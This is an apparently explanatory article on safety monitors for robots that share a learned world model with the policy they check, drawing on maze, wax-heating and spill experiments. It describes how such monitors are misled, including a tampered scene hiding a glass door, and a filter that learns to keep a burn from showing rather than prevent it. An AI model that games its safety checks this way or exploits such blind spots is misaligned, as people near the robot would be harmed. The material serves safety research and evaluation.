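# Safety monitors that must be independent of the world model they check

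## What a safety monitor does and what it can share with the system it checks

A safety monitor is a component that judges whether a machine's next action or current situation is safe. Engineers add one because the policy, the part of the system that proposes actions, is often too complicated to verify, especially when it is a neural network. In older applications such as factory machinery, the monitor usually checks a fairly simple quantity, such as distance or speed.

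In newer robots, the policy and the monitor often use the same world model, a learned model that represents the current situation and predicts how it changes under a given action. The policy uses the predictions to find a good action, and the monitor uses them to decide whether that action is acceptable. Sharing the model adds little computation, since it is already running, and lets the monitor check a few seconds ahead, which a bumper switch cannot do. But one mistake in the model can then affect both the policy and the monitor. If the model has lost track of an obstacle, the policy may steer toward it and the monitor may approve. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one cause. How much it matters depends on which parts of the model the two share, and the easiest way to distinguish those parts is to follow a single decision.

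### One decision, from camera to motor

A wheeled robot driving down a corridor gets images from its camera and speed readings from its wheel sensors. The encoder, which is the first part of the world model, turns these readings into a latent, a short list of numbers that represents the current situation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Its latent has 192 numbers, which represent two colour images of 64 by 64 pixels (about 24,600 values) plus the ball's position and velocity. Training determines what information the latent keeps. The usual training objective rewards predicting the next latent well, which does not ensure that the latent keeps every obstacle.

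The policy now proposes an action, say half a metre per second straight ahead. The dynamics model, the second part of the world model, takes the latent and the action and predicts the next latent. Feeding its output back in gives a forecast several steps long. Many policies have already used the dynamics model to choose the action. For example, the planner in the maze samples 300 candidate plans, predicts each one five steps ahead and favours those whose forecasts end nearest the goal.

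If the monitor approves the action, a low-level controller turns it into motor commands. If the monitor refuses, the system has to do something else. A monitor that can replace the refused action is called a safety filter, and the replacement, called the fallback, may be as simple as braking. All this has to happen within a fraction of a second. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) ran a robot arm at 15 decisions a second, which leaves about 67 milliseconds for each decision. A basic safety filter took about 18 milliseconds.

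The encoder can carry information over from earlier steps. In Cao and Bansal's formulation, it reads each new observation together with the latent that the dynamics model predicted for that moment. This helps when a person walks behind a pillar and the camera loses them for a second, but it can also let old errors persist. In a small proof-of-concept experiment in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) disturbed a single observation and measured the error in the latent one step later. In one recurrent model, the error was 2.26 times what the same disturbance caused in a model without memory. In a different architecture the ratio was 0.65, so lingering errors depend on the design and may not be a property of world models in general.

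### The safety filter's rule

Nothing in the chain so far represents danger. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety constraints and uncertainty bounds often sit outside the world model, which only learns to predict. The designers of a latent safety filter, which works on the latent, have to add a representation of danger themselves.

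They first train a classifier on recordings that people have labelled safe or failed. It gives every latent a margin, a number that is negative when the situation counts as a failure. From the margin they compute a safety value, *V*, which is the lowest margin the robot would meet from this latent onwards if it did everything it could to stay safe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of how close the robot is to inevitable failure. The margin and the value can have opposite signs. A robot ten centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at two metres per second has a positive margin because it has not hit anything yet, but a negative value because it cannot stop in time.

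The rule itself is one line. Write *ẑ* for the next latent that the dynamics model predicts under the proposed action, and *δ* for a threshold that the designers choose:

> Run the policy's action if *V*(*ẑ*) > *δ*; otherwise run the fallback.

Cao and Bansal set the threshold *δ* to 0.15 for a simulated arm, so the filter allows the policy's action when the predicted value is 0.4 and switches to the fallback when it is 0.1. A higher threshold makes the filter intervene earlier, but also makes it intervene unnecessarily more often.

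The rule depends on the world model in several ways, even though it looks like an outside check on the policy. The encoder supplies the latent, and the dynamics model supplies *ẑ*. The value function *V* also depends on the model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that designers obtain both *V* and the fallback policy "entirely within the imagination of the world model", by training on futures the model has predicted. So if the model is wrong about how far the robot slides when it brakes, *V* contains that error before the robot has moved, and the fallback policy may contain it too.

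Filters can share less than this. The maze filter uses a classifier that takes the current latent and the proposed push and estimates whether the ball would touch anything during the push or the braking that follows. It does not predict the next latent. Mootz and colleagues trained the classifier on labels from the simulator. The fallback is a hand-written brake that needs only the ball's velocity. The basic version of the filter shares the planner's encoder but does not use the dynamics model.

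### Four ways to mislead the monitor

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, sorts the ways such a monitor can go wrong by which input fails: the observation, the dynamics, the constraint or the uncertainty. In its example of an observation failure, a mobile robot with an arm uses a world model to approve short sequences of actions. Someone has tampered with the scene beside a glass door, so the camera image yields a latent with no door in it. The policy proposes moving towards an object. The safety world model predicts three seconds without an obstacle and approves the move, and the robot's path runs into the glass.

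Every step after the encoder worked correctly in that story, since the forecast followed from the latent and the verdict followed from the forecast. A similar failure could also happen without an attacker, because clean glass is hard for a camera to detect in ordinary conditions, and Liu and colleagues note that world models can invent objects or underestimate collision risk without malicious input.

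Liu and colleagues describe the other routes in general terms, and for the dynamics route they give gaps in friction, mass, contact and delay as examples. The same door can illustrate these routes. For the dynamics route, suppose the latent does contain the door, but the dynamics model learned its braking distances on a dry floor and today the floor is wet. The model predicts that the robot will stop twenty centimetres short of the glass, the monitor approves, and the robot slides into it.

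In the constraint route, the model's forecast can be accurate but checked against the wrong rule. The model may correctly forecast that the robot will push against the glass, while the rule in force allows the robot to push doors. A designer may have written that rule with wooden doors in mind, or somebody may have altered the robot's instructions.

Many monitors also use the model's uncertainty estimate, a number indicating how unreliable its prediction is likely to be, and refuse when it is high. A frameless glass door may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The prediction is then little better than a guess, and a good uncertainty estimate would rise. If the estimate stays low, the monitor treats the guess as reliable. Cao and Bansal observed cases like this, in which the model was wrong but its uncertainty estimate was low.

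Sorting the failures this way is useful mainly because they need different remedies. A second camera might help with the missing door, but not with the wet floor. A better friction model wouldn't fix the badly written rule. Even a separate sensor may not be enough, since a laser scanner can miss clean glass just as a camera can. Calling a monitor "independent" is therefore not very informative unless we also specify what it is independent of.

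Liu and colleagues judge a safety world model to be stronger than a text filter or a symbolic rule checker because it can reason about the near future. But its verdict depends on the state estimate, the learned dynamics, the interpretation of the constraint, the risk threshold and the calibration of the uncertainty.

### What the surveys ask for, and on what evidence

Liu and colleagues write that when the danger is a confident but false prediction of safety, redundancy "must be independent of the safety world model itself". Their reason is that a single fault in the estimated state, the dynamics model or the uncertainty estimate could otherwise mislead the policy and its monitor together. For some other dangers, such as a plan that sounds reasonable but is physically unsafe, they recommend comparing the planned path with grounded physical constraints. These are limits on measurable quantities,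 such as distance, speed or temperature, that the monitor checks against measurements and not predictions alone.

The reasoning behind the recommendation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues ran no experiment that compares an independent monitor with a shared one. The tools they list beside the recommendation also fit it poorly. SafeDreamer trains an agent with safety costs predicted by a latent world model. VLM-SAFE does something similar for driving, using a vision-language model to guide the estimate of risk. Ensembles are several learned predictors whose disagreement serves as an uncertainty estimate. All of these rely on learned models, and Liu and colleagues' own inventory of safety checkers lists the latent dynamics as the point where SafeDreamer is open to subversion. The list of tools may also be meant to cover a second item in the same row, an audit of the checker's uncertainty,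 and an ensemble is a natural tool for that. But the tools are not examples of independence unless the checker's model differs from the policy's in ways that someone has stated and tested.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that followed in October, is more specific about what monitors and planners can have in common: sensors, latent states, clocks and authority. The last two are easy to overlook. If the policy and monitor share a faulty clock, both may treat a camera image from half a second ago as current. A robot moving at two metres per second would then be a metre beyond the position used in both calculations. Authority means the power to act on the machine. Even if a monitor has its own sensor and reaches the correct verdict, it can't stop the robot if its stop command has to pass through the same frozen computer that is driving the wheels.

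Wang and colleagues ask for layers with "partially independent evidence". "Partially" seems right, because two components on one robot will always have something in common. They also want researchers to state the independence they assume and to test what happens when a handover fails. Their survey draws on 163 works and proposes these steps as future research, but it includes no trial of its own.

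### What a shared monitor can still catch

A monitor that shares a world model with the system it checks may still be useful, but it cannot be relied on to catch errors in the part they share.

A latent filter computes its verdict from the latent and the proposed action. If the door is missing from the latent, the filter receives the same input for a robot in front of the door as for one in an empty corridor, given the same proposed action. Mootz and colleagues prove that it must then return the same verdict for both. That verdict might happen to be a refusal, for instance because the filter refuses such speeds in any corridor, so the filter may sometimes catch the danger but cannot be relied on to do so.

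A policy can also choose badly from an accurate latent. It may take a risky shortcut because its training rewarded speed, or its search may have stopped at a poor plan. A monitor that shares the latent can still catch these errors, and the maze results give some evidence of this. Without a filter, 37% of the planner's episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% with a filter that read the planner's own latent. The filter had the information it needed because the walls never move and the encoder's inputs include the ball's position and velocity.

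The filter achieved part of that improvement by stopping the ball. It cut the share of reachable goals that the ball reached from 72% to 39%, and in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal it braked until time ran out. A reference filter that read the true state from the simulator held wall contacts to 3% and still let the ball reach 74% of the goals, so a filter can catch the planner's bad pushes without losing that many goals.

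The maze also contained a movable block that was visible in the images but absent from the planner's latent. The same filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with about 2% of hazards overall. Contacts with the block still fell from 11% of episodes to 3% when the filter was on, again most likely because a ball that keeps braking hits fewer things of any kind.

A policy that searches through a model's forecasts tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, an effect that Wang and colleagues describe. If the monitor scores those actions with the same dynamics model, the proposals it receives are the ones whose outcomes that model overrates most. The maze experiment does not measure how much this matters, because its filter did not use the dynamics model. But the effect is a reason to distrust a combined error rate calculated by multiplying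 the policy's error rate by the monitor's, since that calculation is valid only if the two fail independently.

### Counting false-safe verdicts

A false-safe verdict is a monitor's approval of an unsafe action. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the monitor approves. An evaluation should also measure the share of safe proposals that the monitor refuses, because a monitor that refuses everything has a false-safe rate of zero but never lets the robot move.

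Liu and colleagues want evaluators of safety monitors to report, alongside the success rate of attacks, how often an execution was predicted safe and turned out unsafe. Their wording leaves the denominator open, and the denominator changes the number a good deal. In the maze data 16.8% of the logged actions were hazards. Applying the measured rates for the filter on the planner's latent to a thousand such actions gives roughly this:

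| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 3 | 165 |
| Safe actions | 581 | 251 |

The filter approved 3 of 168 unsafe actions, a false-safe rate of 1.8%. It approved 584 actions in total, so 0.5% of its approvals were unsafe. A reader who sees only one of these rates needs to know whether it is a share of unsafe actions or of approvals.

An average false-safe rate can also hide shared errors, the failure that matters most here. Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that should keep the error rate at a set level, here 2%, on new examples of the same kind. The filter met that target on hazards as a whole, but its rate on block hazards was about eight times as high. A false-safe rate is informative about shared errors only if evaluators break it down by what the shared part can and cannot represent.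 The target is also only expected to hold for examples like those used in calibration, which were random pushes. Mootz and colleagues leave for future work the extension to pushes that a planner selects.

To measure the rate, a developer has to log what the monitor decided and what happened next for every decision. Logging the model's prediction as well helps the developer find the cause of a failure. If a robot hits a door after the model predicted contact and the monitor let the action pass, the monitor's rule or threshold was wrong. If the model predicted a clear corridor, the fault lies upstream of the monitor, and the developer also needs the latent to tell whether the model missed the door or misjudged the braking distance. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for a longer trace that includes the observation, the latent, the predicted futures, the scores of the candidate actions, the consequence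 and any intervention.

The outcome must come from a source other than the world model, such as a contact sensor, a measured distance or a person who reviews the recording. If the world model's encoder labels the outcome, it may record a collision with a door it missed as a collision-free run. Simulators also warrant some suspicion because, as Wang and colleagues warn, they may leave out the same things as the system under test.

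When the filter brakes, nobody learns whether the refused action would have been unsafe, so a working robot's log is enough to calculate the share of approvals that went wrong but not the false-safe rate. Mootz and colleagues could compute theirs because a simulator shows the result of each push. For other systems, Wang and colleagues propose testing a fixed set of candidate actions both in the learned model and in an independent simulator or at a controlled test site. Accidents are also rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Three hundred approved actions without an accident are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true accident rate of one in a hundred.

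In July 2026 Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that provides paired logs of prediction, verdict and outcome. Until one exists, the published rates will come from individual laboratories that use different robots, test different hazards and quite possibly calculate their rates with different denominators.

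## Two robots whose monitors could not see the hazard

In Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment, the movable block was missing from the latent that the monitor shared with the planner. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines a different kind of missing hazard, using a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate. An infrared camera measured the wax's temperature, which is hard to judge from ordinary colour images.

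In the maze, the encoder discarded information about the hazard, while over the hot plate, the colour camera recorded little such information to begin with. A short proof shows why these two problems need different remedies.

### Why the same latent gets the same verdict

The true situation *x* produces a sensor reading *y*. The encoder turns *y* into a latent *z*, and the filter computes its verdict from *z* and the proposed action *u*:

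> *x* → *y* → *z*, then (*z*, *u*) → accept or refuse

Suppose the ball has the same position and velocity in two situations in the maze, and the planner proposes the same push in both. In the first, the block stands in the ball's path, and in the second it stands somewhere else. If the encoder gives both situations the same latent, the filter receives the same *z* and the same *u* both times, so it has to return the same verdict. It therefore either accepts a collision in the first situation or refuses a harmless push in the second.

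The argument applies to any filter that takes only the latent and the action as inputs. Mootz and colleagues note that this includes a classifier, a safety value computed on the predicted latent, and a monitor of the model's prediction error. A larger classifier would not help, and a stricter threshold would accept fewer collisions but refuse more harmless pushes.

The same reasoning applies to the sensors. If they give identical readings in two situations, each encoder receives the same *y* in both and must produce the same *z* in both, whatever its training. A second encoder can therefore recover information the first one dropped, but not information the sensors never recorded. The block was in the images, so a second encoder had a chance of detecting it. Detecting a quantity that affects no reading requires another sensor.

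### When a longer history does not help

Keeping a record of past latents can help a monitor detect a hidden quantity only if that quantity eventually affects them. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct cases where it never does. In one, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends two metres to either side of the centre, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed. They simulated two runs with the same pole angle. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres off-centre, rolling outwards at half a metre per second. The two runs produced identical latents and prediction errors throughout. The second cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the first left it at the opposite end after 9 seconds. Any monitor that used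 only latents and actions would have produced the same output for both runs at every moment.

If the hidden quantity slightly influences the latent, a monitor can in principle reconstruct it from the history. The weaker the influence, the more the reconstruction has to amplify both the signal and the noise.

The same work offers a measure of how much a latent hides. Write *h* for the true safety margin, which is positive while the system is safe. Pick one reference situation for each latent, and let *D* be the largest amount by which *h* can fall below the reference in any other reachable situation with the same latent. This *D* is the fiber defect, after the mathematical term "fiber" for the set of situations that share a latent. If the filter's reported margin never exceeds the true margin of the reference situation, then

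> true margin ≥ reported margin − *D*

In one worked example, where the hidden quantity settles quickly, the filter reports 0.5 and *D* is 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. If the hidden quantity settles more slowly, *D* grows, and the worst true margin eventually drops below zero while the filter still reports 0.5. If the hidden quantity can grow without limit and safety falls with it, *D* is infinite and no threshold on the latent is strict enough. A latent that leaves something out can still be useful, depending on how far the missing part can drift and how much safety depends on it.

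### Overlap, a count of what a latent mixes up

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which a developer with a log of past runs usually does not have. The defect also can't be used to rank latents when the only record is a yes-or-no label, because a single mixed fiber raises it to its maximum of one. Mootz and colleagues therefore define a quantity for the maze that they can count from logged actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome.

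Two logged situations almost never have exactly the same latent, so they first sort the log into cells, where each cell holds similar latents combined with similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is an invented log with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 15 |

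Cells B and C both contain hazards, and 60 of the 100 safe actions lie in them, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and must not accept any logged hazard has to refuse everything in B and C, including those 60 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so 60% is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse. If it accepted everything in B, it would refuse only 10 safe actions, but it would also accept 5 of the 20 hazards.

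Suppose a block causes all five hazards in B, and another encoder keeps the block's position. That encoder might put the five hazards in a separate cell with five of the safe actions, and leave the other 45 safe actions in a cell with no hazard. The overlap would fall to 15%, and a filter that gives one verdict per cell could accept 85 safe actions without accepting a hazard.

### Three filters for one planner

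Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that differ in where the safety labels enter the training. The first uses a classifier on the planner's own latent, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels. For the second, they trained another world model of the same kind with an added loss for predicting the label, which should push the encoder to keep the information needed for that prediction. The third has a separate, much smaller encoder trained only to predict the label and the time the ball needs to brake. Its latent has 20 numbers instead of 192. All three encoders receive the same images and the ball's position and velocity.

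They then calibrated each filter to miss about 2% of hazards. The classifier gives every action a danger score, and the filter blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and used the eleventh-lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind has at most an 11 in 599 chance, or about 1.8%, of scoring below the threshold and passing.

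To test specifically for the block, they built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and proposed action, and differ only in the position of the block, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and harmless in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the harmless one.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
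|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The filter on the planner's latent separated none of the pairs. It rejected both scenes in 484 of them and accepted both in 116, so it made one mistake in every pair, as the proof requires. The two latents in a pair differed by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between the latents of different scenes, and the classifier's scores for them were almost equal.

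The planner ran on the original world model in every condition, so the jointly trained filter had an encoder that the planner did not use. The filter still lost most of the information about the block. A second encoder was evidently not enough when its training goal was nearly the same as the first one's.

The training goal probably explains why the block disappeared. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) trains the world model both to predict the next latent and to infer, from the first and last latents of a short sequence, which actions came in between. The paper proves that, for linear systems, an encoder that allows perfect success at the second task must retain everything that actions can change within the sequence. No push can move the block, so this guarantee does not cover it. The first task gives little protection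 either, because a latent that omits the block can remain easy to predict except when the ball bounces off the block. This did not matter for the model's original purpose. In the maze without the added block, this kind of model brought the ball to its goal in nine or ten of ten trials, depending on the variant.

Adding a safety loss to a shared encoder can work much better than it did here. In the cart-and-pole experiments of *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders that compress the four numbers describing the cart and pole into two. Half of them had an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The safety margin runs from 1 in the centre of the track to 0 at the edge, and on this scale the median estimated fiber defect was 0.803 without the extra loss and 0.032 with it. The error of the latent dynamics did not reveal this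 difference, and was on average slightly larger for the encoders with the extra loss. One of the encoders without it let the cart run off the track, and the safety margin computed from its latent was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge.

Those encoders had an easier job, though, because they received the true state instead of images, and their extra loss targeted the relevant quantity directly, with ten times the weight of the main loss. The maze encoder had to find the block in images, using a loss that depended only on whether an action was safe and had a weight of one. A stronger or more specific loss might have kept the block in the maze encoder's latent as well, but any hazard the designers hadn't thought of would still be missing from the latent that the planner and the filter share.

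### How a filter can miss 2% overall and 15% of one kind

Conformal calibration limits the average error over all hazards, not the error for each type. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor who gives patients a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else.

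The maze figures work in the same way. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block. The filter on the planner's latent accepts about 15 of those. If it accepts only 3 of the 900 wall hazards, the total is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. Mootz and colleagues do not state the real proportion of block hazards, but the two published rates are consistent only if that proportion is at most about 12%. A hazard has to be fairly rare in the calibration data to be hidden in this way, but it can become common once the robot moves to a different building.

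One crude remedy is to calibrate more strictly. Barber and colleagues show that a method that errs in at most 0.2% of all cases can err in at most 2% of the cases in any group that makes up a tenth of the total. But a stricter filter also refuses more safe actions. In the maze data, at a 0.2% level, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions, compared with 28% for the filter with the separate encoder. Barber and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can protect every possible group of that size without being essentially as conservative.

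Designers can more easily protect a few groups that they name in advance. They could calibrate the maze filter on block hazards alone, but the filter on the planner's latent can't distinguish a block hazard from its safe twin. To refuse the 116 hazards it accepted among the scene pairs, it would have to refuse 116 safe actions as well. The calibration would also help only with hazards that someone had already labeled.

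### What happened when the planner drove

The tests so far used logged random pushes and constructed scenes. Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. In 109 of these, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The table also includes the planner without a filter and the reference filter, which reads the true state from the simulator.

| | No filter | True state | Planner's latent | Jointly trained | Separate encoder |
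|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable goals reached | 72% | 74% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped until time ran out | 0% | 22% | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 37% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and contacts of both kinds fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. This is the best case for independence in the experiment. But the filters on the other two latents led to even fewer contacts, 4% and 1%. On collisions alone, the jointly trained filter was the best of the three, even though it separated just a tenth of the scene pairs. Its rate was low largely because it stopped the robot from moving.

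Dividing contacts by goals changes the ranking less than one might expect. The filter on the planner's latent and the one with the separate encoder each had about one contact for every seven goals reached. The jointly trained filter did better, with one or two contacts in about 35 goals. This is weak evidence for any ranking, because the counts are very small and a filter that stops the ball in difficult episodes will look good by this measure.

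The calibration may partly explain the extra wall contacts with the separate encoder. It allows each of the three filters to miss about 2% of all hazards, so a filter that misses fewer block hazards can miss more wall hazards. If a tenth of the hazards involve the block, the published rates imply that the filter on the planner's latent missed about 0.3% of wall hazards and the one with the separate encoder about 2%. A different share would change these figures but not which filter missed more wall hazards. The ball also kept moving with the separate encoder, which gave it more chances to hit a wall.

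Other details of the experiment make it hard to credit the whole difference to independence. The separate encoder has a different architecture from the other two and a far smaller latent, and it learned from braking times as well as labels. In the runs with the planner, its filter used a classifier that separated 79% of the scene pairs, while the one in the logged tests separated 86%. Each of the two larger encoders was trained only once. All the models learned from an earlier version of the labels that did not count contacts during the push itself. The experiment used only one simulated maze and one world model.

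The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full state, including the block's position, but only 16% when it received the separate encoder's latent. A good part of the refusals must therefore come from the classifier's difficulty with the task, rather than from information missing from the latent. The separate encoder's advantage also depends on how strict the filter has to be. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

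The overlap figures also call for caution because they depend on cell size. With 900 cells and 96,000 logged actions, about 16,000 of them hazards, most cells are bound to contain a hazard, and a single hazard makes every safe action in its cell count as overlapping. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap falls to about 85% for the planner's latent and to 37% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every cell size tested, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

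The maze results show fairly clearly that the separate encoder kept information about the block and the other two mostly did not. The scene pairs hold everything else constant, and the gap between 0% and 86% is too large for a difference in classifiers to explain. But the separate encoder used the same camera as the other two, so all three filters would have failed if fog had hidden the block from that camera.

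### A pan of wax and a colour camera

Kim and colleagues' heat experiments test a hazard that the usual sensor records poorly. The robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the wax was not supposed to exceed 72°C. The policy only held the pan still, so the filter had to lift it in time. The researchers trained the world models on 180 recordings of a person operating the arm, which could only move up and down.

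The experiment compared three filters in 20 trials each. The first received only colour images, and the second received colour and infrared images. The third received only colour images in use, but during training its world model had to reconstruct infrared images as well as colour ones.

| | Colour only | Colour and infrared | Colour only, infrared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about safety in the encoded images | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
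| Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature when the filter intervened | 69 ± 6°C | 71 ± 1.5°C | 67 ± 4°C |

The temperatures are converted from the brightness of the infrared image, assuming that brightness rises evenly with temperature across the camera's range of 57 to 77°C. This assumption fits the stated limit.

The first row uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Write *Y* for the label, safe or unsafe, and *X* for the image. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is what remains afterwards. The figure in the table is the share of the uncertainty that the image removes:

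> [*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)] / *H*(*Y*)

The score runs from 0 for an irrelevant image to 1 for one that settles the question. Infrared images alone scored 0.80. The colour camera looks much better on ordinary accuracy than on this score, at 87% compared with 97% for infrared. But accuracy can mislead when most images are safe. If 85 of 100 are safe, a rule that always answers "safe" is right 85 times even though its answers carry no information.

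Kim and colleagues estimated these figures by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output. The estimates are lower bounds, and they don't distinguish what the camera failed to record from what the encoder dropped. They also come from only 40 recordings, a tenth of which were used for the final evaluation. The infrared score is high partly because the labels come from the infrared image, which counted as unsafe if the average brightness of the wax passed a fixed value.

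With colour images alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The main problem seems to have been its fallback, which left the pan on the plate after the filter intervened, rather than late detection of the heat. The filter intervened at about 69°C on average, which is below the limit, although the spread was wide and extended past it. Kim and colleagues found that the colour-only world model sometimes predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. A fallback that learns from such predictions is unlikely to learn to lift the pan. The missing information therefore damaged both the filter's verdict and its response, because both came from the same world model.

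A simulated vehicle in the same work behaved similarly. With only colour images, it stayed on a hot plate, where the images did not show that it had burnt. If a burn shows only after the vehicle leaves the plate, the filter's classifier marks fewer latents as failures when the vehicle stays than when it drives off, so the filter learns to keep the burn from showing rather than to prevent it.

Strictly, the wax experiment is not a common-cause failure between policy and monitor, because the policy used no world model that the monitor could share. A policy that cooked by colour camera would have lacked the same information as the colour-only filter, so the filter could not have compensated. The lift rate also doesn't measure exactly how often the wax overheated. A trial ended when the filter lifted the pan or when the filter's own learned classifier reported a failure, and in the colour-only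 case that classifier had little information to use.

### Does infrared in training make the monitor independent?

The third filter may be a cheap way to add a second sensor, because the robot needs the infrared camera only in the laboratory. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The training evidently taught the world model something about what lifting does. On held-out recordings, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for predicting safety 16 steps ahead rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that always received infrared images.

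Infrared training did not give the filter a measurement of the temperature. If the wax looks the same at 66°C and at 73°C, no amount of training lets a filter tell the two apart from that picture. The information figure is consistent with this, at 0.15 compared with 0.22 for the model without infrared training. The filter compensated by intervening early and at widely varying temperatures. Only the filter that used infrared images while running consistently waited until the wax was close to the limit.

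The information figure comes from single images, but this kind of world model also has a memory, so it could in principle estimate the heat from how long the pan has been on the plate. The variable timing suggests that it did not estimate the heat well, but the experiment doesn't measure this directly.

Training with infrared improved the response without making the evidence independent. That was enough for this task because lifting a pan too early does no harm. The filter would be much less useful to a cook who needs the wax at 70°C. If both available actions were risky, a filter could not ensure safety by acting early.

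A second task with the same type of arm tested the benefit of an extra sensor that the robot keeps using. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent a spill. A colour camera can show a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues calibrated one filter with the camera alone and another with the camera and a touch sensor in the gripper, both to a target of 12% missed spills. With a full bottle, each filter allowed 14% of the 50 pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the one with the touch sensor allowed 60%. As in the maze, calibration kept the miss rates similar, and the filter with less information refused more harmless actions.

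Even the filters with extra sensors depend on the world model, because its encoder processes their infrared and touch readings and they base their verdicts on its predictions. A simpler monitor for the wax could apply the rule that produced the labels directly to the live infrared image, comparing its average brightness with a fixed number. This would be a grounded physical constraint that uses no encoder or forecast. The limit would have to be lower than 72°C, because wax keeps heating for a while after the pan leaves the plate, and someone would have to measure how much. Kim and colleagues did not include such a monitor in their comparison, so their results don't show how it would have performed against the learned filter that received the same infrared images.

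## Monitors that share the model's predictions and its uncertainty estimate

A fixed limit could protect the wax because an infrared camera measures how hot it is. For many household accidents, no sensor measures a quantity that such a limit could apply to. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. An engineer writing that safety rule by hand would need equations for how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect one another, and the cameras can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. The rule would also have to apply before any sweets leave the bag, because if the arm yanks up the closed end, they will fall out whatever the arm does next.

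It is much easier to tell from a picture that sweets have already spilled. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the spills in their recordings by hand, trained a classifier on the labels, and used a world model to work out which earlier situations lead to a spill. The result is a latent safety filter of the kind described in the first section. Its world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills.

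### How the safety value looks ahead

Finding the safety value *V*, the lowest margin ahead if the robot does its best, would in principle mean checking every possible future. The designers instead use a Bellman equation, which looks only one step ahead and relies on the value of the next latent for the rest:

> *V*(*z*) = min { *ℓ*(*z*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*ẑ*′) }

Here *ℓ*(*z*) is the classifier's margin for the current latent *z*, and *ẑ*′ is the latent that the dynamics model predicts after action *a*. The equation takes the maximum over actions because the robot can choose the safest one. It then takes the minimum of the present margin and the future value, so a spill in the current state counts as a failure even if every later state is safe.

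Suppose the arm has lifted the bag slightly and the margin is 0.6. Pulling harder leads to a latent with a value of −0.3, and lowering the bag leads to one with a value of 0.2. The current value is the smaller of the margin and the better action's value, so it is 0.2 and the situation is still safe. After a hard yank, the margin may still be 0.6 because nothing has spilled. But if even the best action now leads to a value of −0.1, the current value is −0.1 and a spill is inevitable.

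Since *V* appears on both sides, the designers start with a guess and correct it repeatedly, using futures that the world model predicts. A latent for the bag has 98,304 numbers, far too many for a table of values, so a neural network learns an approximation. The designers also add a discount *γ*, a number slightly below 1, which makes the corrections settle on a single answer:

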